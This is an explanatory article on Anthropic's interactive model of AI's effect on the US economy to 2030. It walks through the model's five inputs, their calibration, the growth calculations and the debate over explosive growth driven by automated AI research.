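# Anthropic's interactive model of AI and the US economy to 2030

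## What the tool is and what it asks

The Econ Scenario Explorer is an interactive web page about how artificial intelligence could affect the US economy by 2030. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, released it on 9 September 2026. A visitor answers five questions about how AI will develop, and an economic model computes the resulting growth, wages and unemployment. The page, titled *What will our economic future look like?*, also presents three ready-made sets of assumptions, named modest, substantial and extreme, and shows how 10,980 US adults answered the five questions.

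*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model behind the page, a system of 44 equations that a computer solves month by month from 2024 to 2030. Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI. He joined the University of Virginia in 2018 and, according to the Richmond Fed, gained a seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The model's treatment of research comes from Charles I. Jones's 1995 theory of growth. The other co-authors are Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. The Anthropic Institute published the technical report, and its head, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, directed the project.

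Anthropic has a stake in how people picture the economics of AI, so it matters who else reviewed the model. Eighteen economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. One of them was Daron Acemoglu, whose own published estimate of AI's effect on output is slightly below the modest scenario. In response to the comments, the authors changed the model so that AI can raise the return to capital and wages in the most affected occupations can diverge from wages elsewhere.

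On the day of the release, Scott Horsley, chief economics correspondent of the US public broadcaster NPR, reported on the explorer and interviewed Clark and Korinek. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) presented it as a way for people to test their own assumptions. Horsley described the mildest outcome as a gentle lift to growth with little effect on workers, and the most extreme as one in which nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of those find new ones. He quoted two passages from what he called a blog post; both are in the technical report. Clark placed himself between AI experts, who tend to expect AI to spread rapidly, and more cautious economists. He expects the technology to improve very fast but to reach the economy more slowly than people think.

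Clark's view is not built into the tool, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their stated purpose is to allow comparison between published estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which differ by orders of magnitude. Because each estimate comes from its own framework, a reader can't easily tell where two of them disagree. Putting both into one model turns the disagreement into something like "you think firms will use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, and I think 20." McCrory gave a more practical reason in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026): scenarios let people plan, and which one happens depends partly on what people choose.

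The description "no forecast" fits the tool's inputs better than its model, which still produces a conditional prediction that if AI becomes this capable and spreads this far, GDP will be higher by a given amount. That prediction can be wrong even if every input turns out right. Users also can't change every assumption. For example, no setting lets AI take over physical work, because the model limits AI's direct effects to office and professional occupations.

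### From a nurse's day to the national economy

The page opens with the example of a nurse, whose job Anthropic describes as a bundle of tasks taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. She checks on patients, draws blood, triages new arrivals, charts vital signs and orders supplies for the ward. Some tasks stay the same, such as bathing a patient, which AI can't do. AI can help her draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's schedule, which economists call augmentation because she still does the task. AI may also chart the vital signs or order the supplies on its own, which is automation. Some tasks are new, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI system has proposed.

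In the model, a task is a type of work, such as charting vital signs, and an instance is one performance of it, such as charting one patient's vital signs at eight in the morning. The model uses both because AI spreads instance by instance. For example, AI might be able to chart vital signs in every hospital, while hospitals use it for only 40 percent of the instances of that task.

Automation and augmentation may save the same amount of money on a given chart, but the money goes to different people. When the nurse charts with AI's help, she still does the work and is paid for it. When AI charts alone, the model treats the work as done by capital (the machines, buildings and software that produce things alongside people), and the payment goes to whoever owns the system.

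The page describes three scenarios after the nurse example. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme one, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and does nearly all of them alone. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

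### The five questions

The visitor then answers a series of questions, each of which sets one quantity in the model. The examples below are the values Korinek and colleagues chose for 2030 in the substantial scenario.

| Question | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what tasks can AI do? | capability share (m) | 0.30: AI can affect tasks that account for 30 percent of all pay |
| Adoption: how much do people use AI? | adoption share (d) | 0.40: four in ten instances of those tasks involve AI |
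| Autonomy: how much does AI do by itself? | automation share (ψ) | 0.75: AI does three in four of those instances alone |
| Productivity: how much more productive does AI make people? | gain per task (a) | 0.45: a dollar spent on the task buys 57 percent more of it |
| Adjustment: how long does it take people to find a new job? | search discount (μ) | 0.08: an hour spent looking outside one's old occupation group is worth about five minutes inside it |

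The first row is consistent with the page's statement that AI in this scenario can do "half of all knowledge work", because the row counts tasks across the whole economy. Knowledge work employs 62.4 percent of US workers, so 30 percent of all tasks is equal to 48 percent of knowledge workers' tasks. Coverage of the release often gives a third number, 12 percent of tasks, which is the capability share multiplied by the adoption share (0.30 × 0.40).

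The gain of 0.45 is a natural logarithm. Raising the number e (about 2.718) to that power gives 1.57, which means 57 percent more output for the same cost. The same output therefore costs 36 percent less, so a job that took an hour of paid time now takes the equivalent of 38 minutes. Economists like logarithms because successive gains add up. Two successive gains of 57 percent compound to 146 percent, but in logarithms the total is simply 0.45 plus 0.45, or 0.90. For small changes, the logarithm and the percentage are nearly the same, so 0.03 is about 3 percent.

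The model has other settings that the five questions don't cover. One is the new-task ratio, the number of new tasks for people created for each task AI takes over. Others govern how fast growing occupations advertise jobs, how slowly knowledge workers' pay adjusts, and how readily the economy adds capital. Korinek and colleagues held all of these at the substantial scenario's values when they ran the survey answers through the model, but they write that users of the explorer can set them freely. A visitor who answers only the five questions therefore accepts someone else's judgment on the rest, even though the capital setting alone can turn a rise in average pay into a fall.

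With the controls at their aggressive end, the tool produces an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*. At the other end, adoption is zero and AI has no effect on the economy. Gizmodo mistakenly calls the tool Anthropic's Economic Index, which is a separate project that measures how people use AI now. The page is labeled version 1.0, September 2026, and Anthropic expects to revise it.

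### Reading the results

The page lists its results under four headings. The first is gross domestic product (GDP), which Korinek defined on the podcast Clearer Thinking as the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year.

Nearly every result is a gap between two imagined economies, one with AI and one without. The one without, called the no-AI path, grows 2 percent a year, with 1.67 points from higher output per worker and 0.33 from a growing labor force. Going by the page's dollar figures, its GDP reaches about $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. In the substantial scenario, GDP is "8.3 percent" higher than that $33.5 trillion, so the economy grows by a good deal more than 8.3 percent between now and 2030.

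The technical report also uses a second measure of output, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. A clinic that sees 103 patients a day instead of 100, with the same staff and equipment, has raised its TFP by 3 percent. If it sees the extra three because it bought another scanner, its output has risen but its TFP may not have. In the model, AI raises GDP both by raising TFP and by increasing capital, so the gain in GDP is larger than the gain in TFP.

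Job changes come second, and the page illustrates them with a flow of 100 workers. About 62 do knowledge work in 2026, and by 2030 AI has displaced 2.5 of them. Of those 2.5, 1.8 have moved to other occupations and 0.7 still need to. Unemployment in the model rises when people leave shrinking occupations faster than growing ones absorb them.

Wages are third, and the page's wording is easy to misread. Anthropic writes that wages for knowledge workers "don't rise" in the substantial scenario, but this is relative to the path without AI, where wages would be 0.3 percent higher. On that no-AI path, wages grow 1.67 percent a year after inflation, or about 6 percent from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. A knowledge worker who keeps a job in the substantial scenario would therefore see pay grow by more than 5 percent over those three and a half years.

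The last heading is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. It is about 60 percent, with the rest going to owners of capital. A falling labor share needn't mean that workers earn less. If national income grows from 100 to 110 while the labor share drops from 60 to 55 percent, workers' income rises from 60 to 60.5 and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 49.5. In all three scenarios the labor share falls, but workers' total income ends up at or slightly above what it would have been without AI.

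### Who counts as a knowledge worker

All of this depends on a line through the labor market. Korinek and colleagues sort workers with the federal government's Standard Occupational Classification, which has 22 major civilian groups. Twelve of them make up what the technical report calls "cognitive" occupations and the explorer calls knowledge work:

- management; business and financial operations; legal
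- computer and mathematical; architecture and engineering; life, physical and social science
- education and library; community and social service; arts, design, entertainment, sports and media
- healthcare practitioners and technical; sales; office and administrative support

The other ten are healthcare support, protective service, food preparation, cleaning and grounds maintenance, personal care, farming, construction, repair, production and transportation. AI directly affects tasks only in the first set, but it affects the second indirectly, for instance when faster design and permitting lead to more building projects and so more demand for construction workers.

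The nurse from the top of the page appears again further down, where Anthropic gives electricians and nurses as examples of work that AI affects less and that displaced coders and call center staff might have to move into. The technical report similarly illustrates the search discount with a software engineer who cannot become a nurse overnight. Electricians fit because they belong to construction, but the classification puts registered nurses under healthcare practitioners and technical, which is on the knowledge-work list. A coder who becomes a registered nurse therefore stays in the same group, so the search discount doesn't apply and the new nurse earns the same wage as the remaining coders. A coder who becomes a nursing assistant does leave the group, because that job is in healthcare support.

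The slip doesn't change the explorer's numbers, because the model counts the workers in two pools and doesn't track individuals. But it shows how coarse the pools are. All workers within a pool are interchangeable and earn the same wage, so the model treats a move from programming to nursing as a change of employer, although in reality it requires a degree and a license. The model therefore makes the transition look easier than it is. The authors' informal description of the second group as "manual and interpersonal work" also fits badly, because teachers and social workers are in the first.

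Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that any two-way split of occupations is a simplification, but on average theirs tracks where people use AI. To show this, they use the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people already use Claude significantly, counting assistive use at half. That share averages 22 percent in the knowledge occupations and 1 percent in the rest.

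## What AI can do and how much it is used

The explorer's first two questions set the capability share, m, and the adoption share, d. If AI can draft contracts and lawyers use it for one draft in ten, contract drafting's entire share of total 2024 pay counts toward m, and its adoption share is 0.10.

What AI can do and how much it is used "always enter as a product" in the model, Korinek and colleagues write. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, which gives 0.12. That figure includes instances that a worker does with AI's help. An AI that could affect only 20 percent of tasks would also give 0.12 if people used it for 60 percent of the instances. With the other settings unchanged, the model would then return almost exactly the same GDP for 2030. If nobody uses AI, the product is zero, and Korinek told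 NPR that even an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact in that case.

Dividing by 0.624, the knowledge workers' share of employment, gives the shares of knowledge work in the table.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability share (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| m as a share of knowledge work | 22% | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Adoption share (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
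| Instances AI performs (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| m × d as a share of knowledge work | 2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |

The product has to grow about threefold from mid-2026 to reach the modest scenario, ninefold for the substantial one and 21-fold for the extreme one. Even the extreme scenario is milder than Anthropic's description suggests, because adoption stops at 60 percent. People still handle four in ten instances of the affected tasks without AI, and just over half of all knowledge work involves no AI.

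### Where the 0.14 comes from

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) supplied the starting value for capability. Korinek and colleagues also use its measure, observed exposure, to defend the line between knowledge work and other work. The measure starts from the O*NET task lists for about 800 occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory took a rating for each task from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who judged whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind Claude) could at least halve the time the task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

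Massenkoff and McCrory then searched records of Claude use from August and November 2025 for work-related use on each feasible task. A task with enough such use counts as covered, but at half weight if the use is assistive. They averaged the tasks within each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it. Computer programmers have the highest coverage at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none. The average over all occupations is 0.14, the value used in the model.

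This measure shows where AI has entered working life, or at least where Claude has. It shows much less about what AI can do, because Massenkoff and McCrory designed it to track the gap between feasible and actual use. That gap is large. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 raters judged 94 percent of tasks feasible for a language model, while Claude covered 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills. They agree with the raters that a language model could speed this up, but they found no one using Claude for it. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking can all limit use.

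So the model's starting value for capability is itself a measure of use. The 2030 values come from a different yardstick. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 as the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of the Eloundou feasibility ratings. Those ratings concern the language models of early 2023, and the basic version assumes that the model can read only 2,000 words at a time and knows no recent facts. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 is therefore a switch from counting what people do with AI to counting what AI could do. By the second standard, AI may have reached the modest scenario's capability share before the model's clock even starts. (The survey of US adults uses a third yardstick, a count of eight named tasks.)

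Three smaller choices also lower the 0.14 figure. The model's m is supposed to include assisted tasks in full, so giving them half weight understates it. Giving them full weight could raise the figure to 0.28 at most. Tasks with little use count as zero, and the data were already more than half a year old by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge all three and call the figure conservative.

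Another problem, which they don't discuss, is that m is a share of pay but they calibrate it with shares of working time and employment. This makes no difference within the model, because everyone starts on the same wage. But in late 2022 the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than the unexposed ones, so weighting by actual pay would raise both the 0.14 and the 0.624.

Relying on Claude data alone adds error whose direction is harder to determine. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up a third of conversations on Claude's consumer site in November 2025 and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. A task that people mostly do with another company's assistant could miss the threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory report that different thresholds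 and weights barely change the ranking of occupations. This supports comparisons between occupations, such as programmers and cooks, but the explorer needs an accurate level, and the level could be far off even if the ranking is stable.

### Where the 0.10 comes from

Nobody counts the instances of a task across the economy, so no survey measures d directly. Korinek and colleagues started from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions US firms every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the survey's special AI questions for November 2025 to January 2026. It reports that 18 percent of firms, with 32 percent of employment, used AI in some business function. In 23 percent of firms, with 41 percent of employment, workers used AI in their own tasks.

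These figures count every firm that uses AI at all. A law firm that runs one contract in fifty through an AI system counts the same as one that runs all of them. Bonney and colleagues also found that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, and 65 percent used it for three or fewer tasks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the survey covers 15 business functions. Korinek and colleagues reason that firm shares therefore overstate the share of instances, and they set d at 0.10.

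They give no formula for that step, but if firms with 32 percent of employment use AI, an economy-wide d of 0.10 implies that workers in those firms use it for about three in ten instances of the affected tasks. That might seem high, since most firms use AI narrowly. But m already leaves out most tasks for which hardly anyone uses AI, so lowering d because firms use AI on few tasks partly makes the same deduction twice. The overlap is only partial because one firm may use AI for writing and another for document analysis, in which case each task does have a low adoption share.

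Surveys of workers come closer to measuring the quantity the model requires. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of how people use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their jobs. Equitable Growth, the research organization that published the paper, summarizes adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 40 percent of tasks have adoption rates above 20 percent, but fewer than 3 percent have rates above 50 percent, and none has a rate above 70 percent.

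A simple average over those tasks must be above 8 percent, while the model assumes that AI performs 1.4 percent of task instances in mid-2026. These figures are consistent if workers who use AI for a task do so at most about one time in six. That is possible, but the actual share of task instances AI performs today could also be two or three times what the model assumes.

Estimates from firm surveys vary far more. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), estimates of work-related AI adoption in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent in an earlier comparison of 16 surveys. The spread has not narrowed since. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted in the same months as the Census questions. In that survey, 78 percent of US businesses reported some use of AI.

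TechInformed, a trade publication, attributes much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent to firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but 56.2 percent of employment, and they adopt AI earlier. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises them only to 32 percent, or 41 percent for workers' own use, so firm size can't explain the whole gap. Most of it probably comes from differences in what the surveys ask and whom they ask. The Census Bureau also revised its main AI question in November 2025, so comparisons across that date mix real growth with the effect of the new wording.

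### The path from 2026 to 2030

These doubts about the starting values do not affect the levels of m and d in 2030, because the user sets those directly. The starting values do determine how much and how fast m and d have to change to reach those levels, which affects growth rates and unemployment along the way. They also affect whether a given 2030 value looks believable.

Between the two dates, m and d each follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that economists often use for the spread of a technology. Growth is slow at first, fastest when the curve is halfway to its ceiling, and slow again near the top. For the capability share the formula is

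m(t) = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

where t is the date in years, T is the date at which m reaches half its ceiling, and k sets the steepness. The ceiling of 0.624 means that all knowledge work, and nothing else, eventually comes within AI's reach. Taken literally this includes bathing patients, since nurses are on the knowledge-work list, but the scenarios stop well short of the ceiling. The adoption share follows the same formula with a ceiling of 1.

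A user who picks a value for 2030 has thereby picked the steepness, because only one such curve passes through both the mid-2026 value and the chosen one, three and a half years later:

k = (1/3.5) × ln[ (0.624 − 0.14)/0.14 × m₂₀₃₀/(0.624 − m₂₀₃₀) ]

If the 2030 figure is 0.30, k is 0.33. The extreme scenario's figure of 0.50 requires a k of 0.75, and the modest scenario's 0.20 requires a k of only 0.14. For adoption, the corresponding values of k are 0.51, 0.74 and 0.23.

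In the substantial scenario, neither S-curve reaches its halfway point before 2030, so both are still accelerating throughout the period the model covers. AI performs 1.4 percent of task instances in mid-2026, 2.8 percent in mid-2027, 5.3 percent in mid-2028 and 12 percent at the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, the share is already near 12 percent in mid-2028. But in mid-2027 the three scenarios are at about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.5 percent, and these differences would be hard to detect because no one can measure the starting point well.

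Equal products give "almost exactly" the same results, rather than identical ones, because the curves leading to them differ. Suppose a user reaches 12 percent with a capability share of 0.6 and an adoption share of 0.2. The capability curve then has to rise steeply, and AI performs about 7 percent of instances in mid-2028 instead of 5. More of the displacement comes early, so workers have more time to find new jobs by 2030, and GDP growth in the last year is lower.

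### How fast adoption could go

AI experts and economists disagree about the speed of adoption. Korinek and colleagues chose values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which they say are below the recent rapid uptake of the leading language models. They add that the values may also reflect the much slower spread of past technologies, citing work on hybrid corn and the electric dynamo. Appel and colleagues write that economically important technologies took around half a century to spread fully across the United States.

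Appel and colleagues also estimate that Claude is spreading about ten times as fast. Between August and November 2025, Claude use per person became noticeably more even across US states. If this continued, the states would reach parity in two to five years. They warn that the estimate rests on a three-month change and can't rule out much slower convergence. Parity between states also doesn't imply a high level of use. If workers in every state used AI for 1 percent of the instances it could handle, the states would be at parity and d would be 0.01.

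JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses payment records, which avoid the problem of people misreporting what they do, and also finds that AI is spreading faster than electricity, personal computers and the internet did. But most of the evidence for fast adoption, including these subscription payments, concerns how soon people and firms start using AI, whereas d depends on how much of their work they then do with it. The extreme scenario requires the average affected task to reach an adoption share of 0.60 by 2030. In the worker survey, fewer than 3 percent of tasks currently have at least half of their workers using AI at all.

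Recent growth in the share of firms using AI also points to the lower end. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations of using AI with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14 percent. Their expectations were about right by late 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months. Just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 3 points above the 18 percent of the preceding winter. Another 3 points every half year would double the share of firms using AI by 2030. If adopters didn't also use it more intensively, d would double too, to the modest scenario's 0.20.

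A straight line is a crude forecast, though, and use within firms could deepen abruptly. When a company builds AI into its invoicing system, the adoption share for that task can go from near zero to near one without any clerk choosing to use it. There are early signs of this in business traffic to Claude, where the share going to office and administrative tasks rose 3 percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13 percent. The gradual adoption of tools by individual workers may therefore be a poor guide to software that firms install once and leave running. This seems to be the best argument for 0.40 or more, but it applies much better to routine, high-volume work than to other knowledge work.

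### Whether better AI spreads faster

The model treats capability and adoption as separate inputs, so changing one does not change the other. In practice, greater capability probably increases adoption, because a more reliable AI needs less checking and firms that have already set it up for one task can extend it to the next with little extra work. If so, a user who raises capability (m) should usually raise adoption (d) as well. Moving from the substantial scenario's capability share to the extreme scenario's raises the product of the two inputs from 12 to 20 percent, while raising adoption as well brings it to 30 percent.

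New AI capabilities also tend to lower the adoption share, d, because it is an average over all affected tasks and each newly affected task starts with no users. If m doubled overnight from 0.14 to 0.28 and nobody used AI for any of the new tasks, d would halve to 0.05 and the product of m and d would stay at 1.4 percent. To hold d constant, people have to take up each new capability as fast as it arrives. They may also be less willing to hand over the later tasks. Appel and colleagues found that Claude's success rate in November 2025 fell as tasks got longer, so users have most reason to hesitate over work at the edge of what AI can do.

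Whether better models will increase adoption probably depends on what is holding it back. They will help if firms hesitate because AI makes mistakes, but not if the obstacle is a law that requires a pharmacist's signature. The built-in scenarios raise capability and adoption together, which fits the first case. Jack Clark's view that AI will get extremely good but enter the economy slowly is closer to the second, and none of the three scenarios represents it. He gave NPR no numbers, but combining the extreme scenario's capability share with the modest scenario's adoption share gives 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent of task instances. That is slightly less AI use than the substantial scenario assumes, even though the AI would be more capable.

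## How a gain on each task becomes economic growth

In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's task instances by 2030, and the benefit depends on how much cheaper it makes each one. The explorer's fourth question sets this gain per task, a, measured as the fall in the logarithm of an instance's cost. The gain can come from a worker finishing sooner with AI's help or from an AI system doing the job alone more cheaply than the worker did.

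For mid-2026, a is 0.30 in the modest scenario, 0.35 in the substantial one and 0.45 in the extreme one, so the same piece of work costs 26, 30 or 36 percent less than it did before AI. The scenarios start with the same capability and adoption but differ in how useful AI already is. After that, a stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario and rises in a straight line to 0.45 by 2030 in the substantial one and 0.80 in the extreme one. At 0.80, a dollar buys more than twice as much of the work as it did before AI.

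Korinek and colleagues base the 2026 values on field trials and on results from firms at the frontier of AI use. In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used people's conversations with Claude to estimate a gain of 1.6, about four times the model's values. A gain of 1.6 would cut the cost of $100 worth of work to $20. Part of the gap probably comes from work that the conversations don't show, such as checking the answer and fitting it into a larger project.

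The trial evidence could understate or overstate what AI saves. A typical trial compares workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't, so it measures assistance. In the substantial scenario, though, AI does three quarters of its instances alone, and the model applies the same 0.45 to those. Software that needs no worker could save far more than 36 percent. But people tend to use AI first where it helps most. As adoption rises from 10 to 40 percent, firms will add instances on which AI saves less, which lowers the average saving. The rise from 0.35 to 0.45 assumes that better AI more than makes up for this.

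### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

Korinek and colleagues use the economist Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem to convert savings on some tasks into a gain for the whole economy. Under this theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, total productivity rises by the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of all spending. If trucking takes 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same people and equipment. The theorem holds for small improvements in an efficient economy, and economists can apply it without knowing how industries are connected.

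For the substantial scenario, the calculation is

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The capability share, m, is multiplied by 0.6 because it is a share of pay, and pay is 60 percent of national income. Tasks that account for 30 percent of pay therefore account for 18 percent of all spending. People use AI for 40 percent of the instances of these tasks, so AI affects 7.2 percent of spending. A saving of 0.45 on that 7.2 percent raises TFP by about 3 percent.

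The same multiplication gives 0.7 percent in the modest scenario. Wachter and Wachter, in a paper on AI, growth and financial markets, cite the same figure from Daron Acemoglu, but his covers ten years. Acemoglu was the first to apply Hulten's theorem to AI this way. Much of the disagreement between economists about AI and productivity is about the three numbers being multiplied.

The simple product overstates large gains. When AI makes a task much cheaper, people spend a smaller part of their money on it, so further savings on that task matter less. How quickly its share of spending shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which the model sets at 0.5. At that value, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of contract reviews leads people to buy only about 5 percent more of them, and total spending on contract reviews goes down. Leaving aside a small contribution from research,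 the model's formula for TFP then becomes

TFP gain = −2 × ln[1 − 0.6 × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2))]

The table compares the two calculations when AI performs 12 percent of task instances, as it does in the substantial scenario.

| Gain per task (a) | Extra output per dollar | TFP gain, simple product | TFP gain, model's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.45 | 57% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
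| 0.80 | 123% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 1.60 | 395% | 12.2% | 8.4% |
| AI does the work for free | no limit | no limit | 16.1% |

In the last row, AI does its share of the work at no cost, yet TFP rises by only 16 percent, because everything else still costs as much as before. Economists call the remaining tasks bottlenecks or weak links. The limit exists only if σ is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the share of spending on the tasks AI does stays the same, and the simple product is correct for a gain of any size.

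The evidence for 0.5 is thin. Korinek and colleagues trace it to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. In the substantial scenario, the choice of value hardly affects TFP, as the second row shows, but it matters a great deal in the dispute over explosive growth.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, TFP ends up 3.1 percent above the no-AI path, while GDP ends up 8.3 percent above it. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, such as machines, software and buildings. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and capital earns a little over 40 percent of national income, so the extra capital adds about 5 points to GDP. Higher unemployment takes away about half a point because fewer people are working.

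In the first-order version of the model's equations, firms in the substantial scenario would want about 17 percent more capital if its rental price didn't change. About 5 of those percentage points come from growth itself, since an economy that produces more uses more equipment. The other 12 come from automation, because an instance that AI does alone requires software and servers where it used to require a worker. Capital then becomes more expensive, so the actual increase is smaller.

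Automation therefore raises GDP even though the automation share is not in the TFP formula. If AI only assisted workers in this scenario, TFP would still rise by 3 percent, but GDP would rise by a little under 5 percent. The GDP figure overstates the benefit because the extra capital, unlike the TFP gain, wears out and must first be paid for by consuming less or borrowing from abroad.

In the model, the capital stock without AI is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so an extra 13.8 percent is worth about half a year of GDP, or $16 trillion by 2030. Korinek and colleagues concede that their setting for the supply of capital is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that it is justified because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

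So far, the data-center boom has affected US GDP mainly through spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model and estimated that construction and equipment purchases had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6 percent. Those figures measure the effect on demand, whereas the explorer models what the economy can produce once the machines are running. Furman believes AI has started to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs debatable.

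The timing of the gains also affects annual growth. In the substantial scenario, the share of task instances AI performs rises from about 7 to 12 percent during 2029, so GDP grows by 5.4 percent that year, even though AI has added only 8.3 percent to the level of GDP since 2024.

### Faster research

AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas in the model, but the effect is tiny. Following Jones's theory of growth, the model has a stock of ideas, A, which makes every hour of work more productive, and a research budget, R. With the values that Korinek and colleagues chose, the equation is

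growth rate of ideas = ν × R / A^2.86

where ν is a constant. Ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easier ones first, and the exponent measures how much harder. If the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent, the research budget has to rise by almost 3 percent to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The figure comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues of how much research past progress required.

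Even without AI, research spending has to grow by about 4.8 percent a year, much faster than GDP, to keep ideas growing at a steady 1.67 percent a year. The model therefore raises research spending from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI.

AI adds to research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32 percent above the no-AI path, so the research budget is 32 percent larger too. Over the last year before 2030, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent. But most of the increase in GDP comes late, so by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher than it would have been. If the larger research budget lasted, the stock would eventually be about 10 percent higher, but that would take decades.

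Under this setup, AI helps a laboratory no more than it helps an average business. But AI helps most with programming and other computer work, which is a large part of what many researchers do. Laboratories could therefore gain much more than the average business, although experiments with cells or materials would still take time. Korinek and colleagues say their research effects are "likely a lower bound".

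They also leave out recursive self-improvement, which is AI helping to build better AI. New ideas in the model make workers more productive, but they never make AI more capable or cheaper. Korinek and colleagues describe the gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into a, the gain per task, so the user has to decide how much AI will improve itself and set a to match. As the earlier table shows, bottlenecks soon limit the effect of raising a alone. A user who expects rapid self-improvement would therefore also need to raise the capability share, and adoption too if they think firms would use the new capabilities.

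### The dispute over explosive growth

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent (Shenk, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). Wachter and Wachter expect long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk around it. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes an earlier exercise by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. In that scenario, growth reaches 18 percent a year, but wages fall by about 85 percent.

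The explorer's extreme scenario is near the upper end, with GDP growing 15.4 percent in the year to 2030 because AI takes over a great deal of work in a short time. Capability and adoption both have ceilings in the model, so growth would slow as they approached those ceilings. This growth isn't explosive in the strict sense, which means that it keeps accelerating because each advance speeds up the next.

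Explosive growth in the strict sense requires feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* with a simple model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In the model, a machine improves itself at a speed that depends on how capable it already is. If doubling its capability less than doubles the yearly improvement, percentage growth fades toward zero. If it more than doubles the yearly improvement, capability goes to infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. The outcome depends on whether the machine's rising capability outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

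*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole economy. AI does ordinary production as well as research on software and chips, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. In the basic version, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough to reach that point, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

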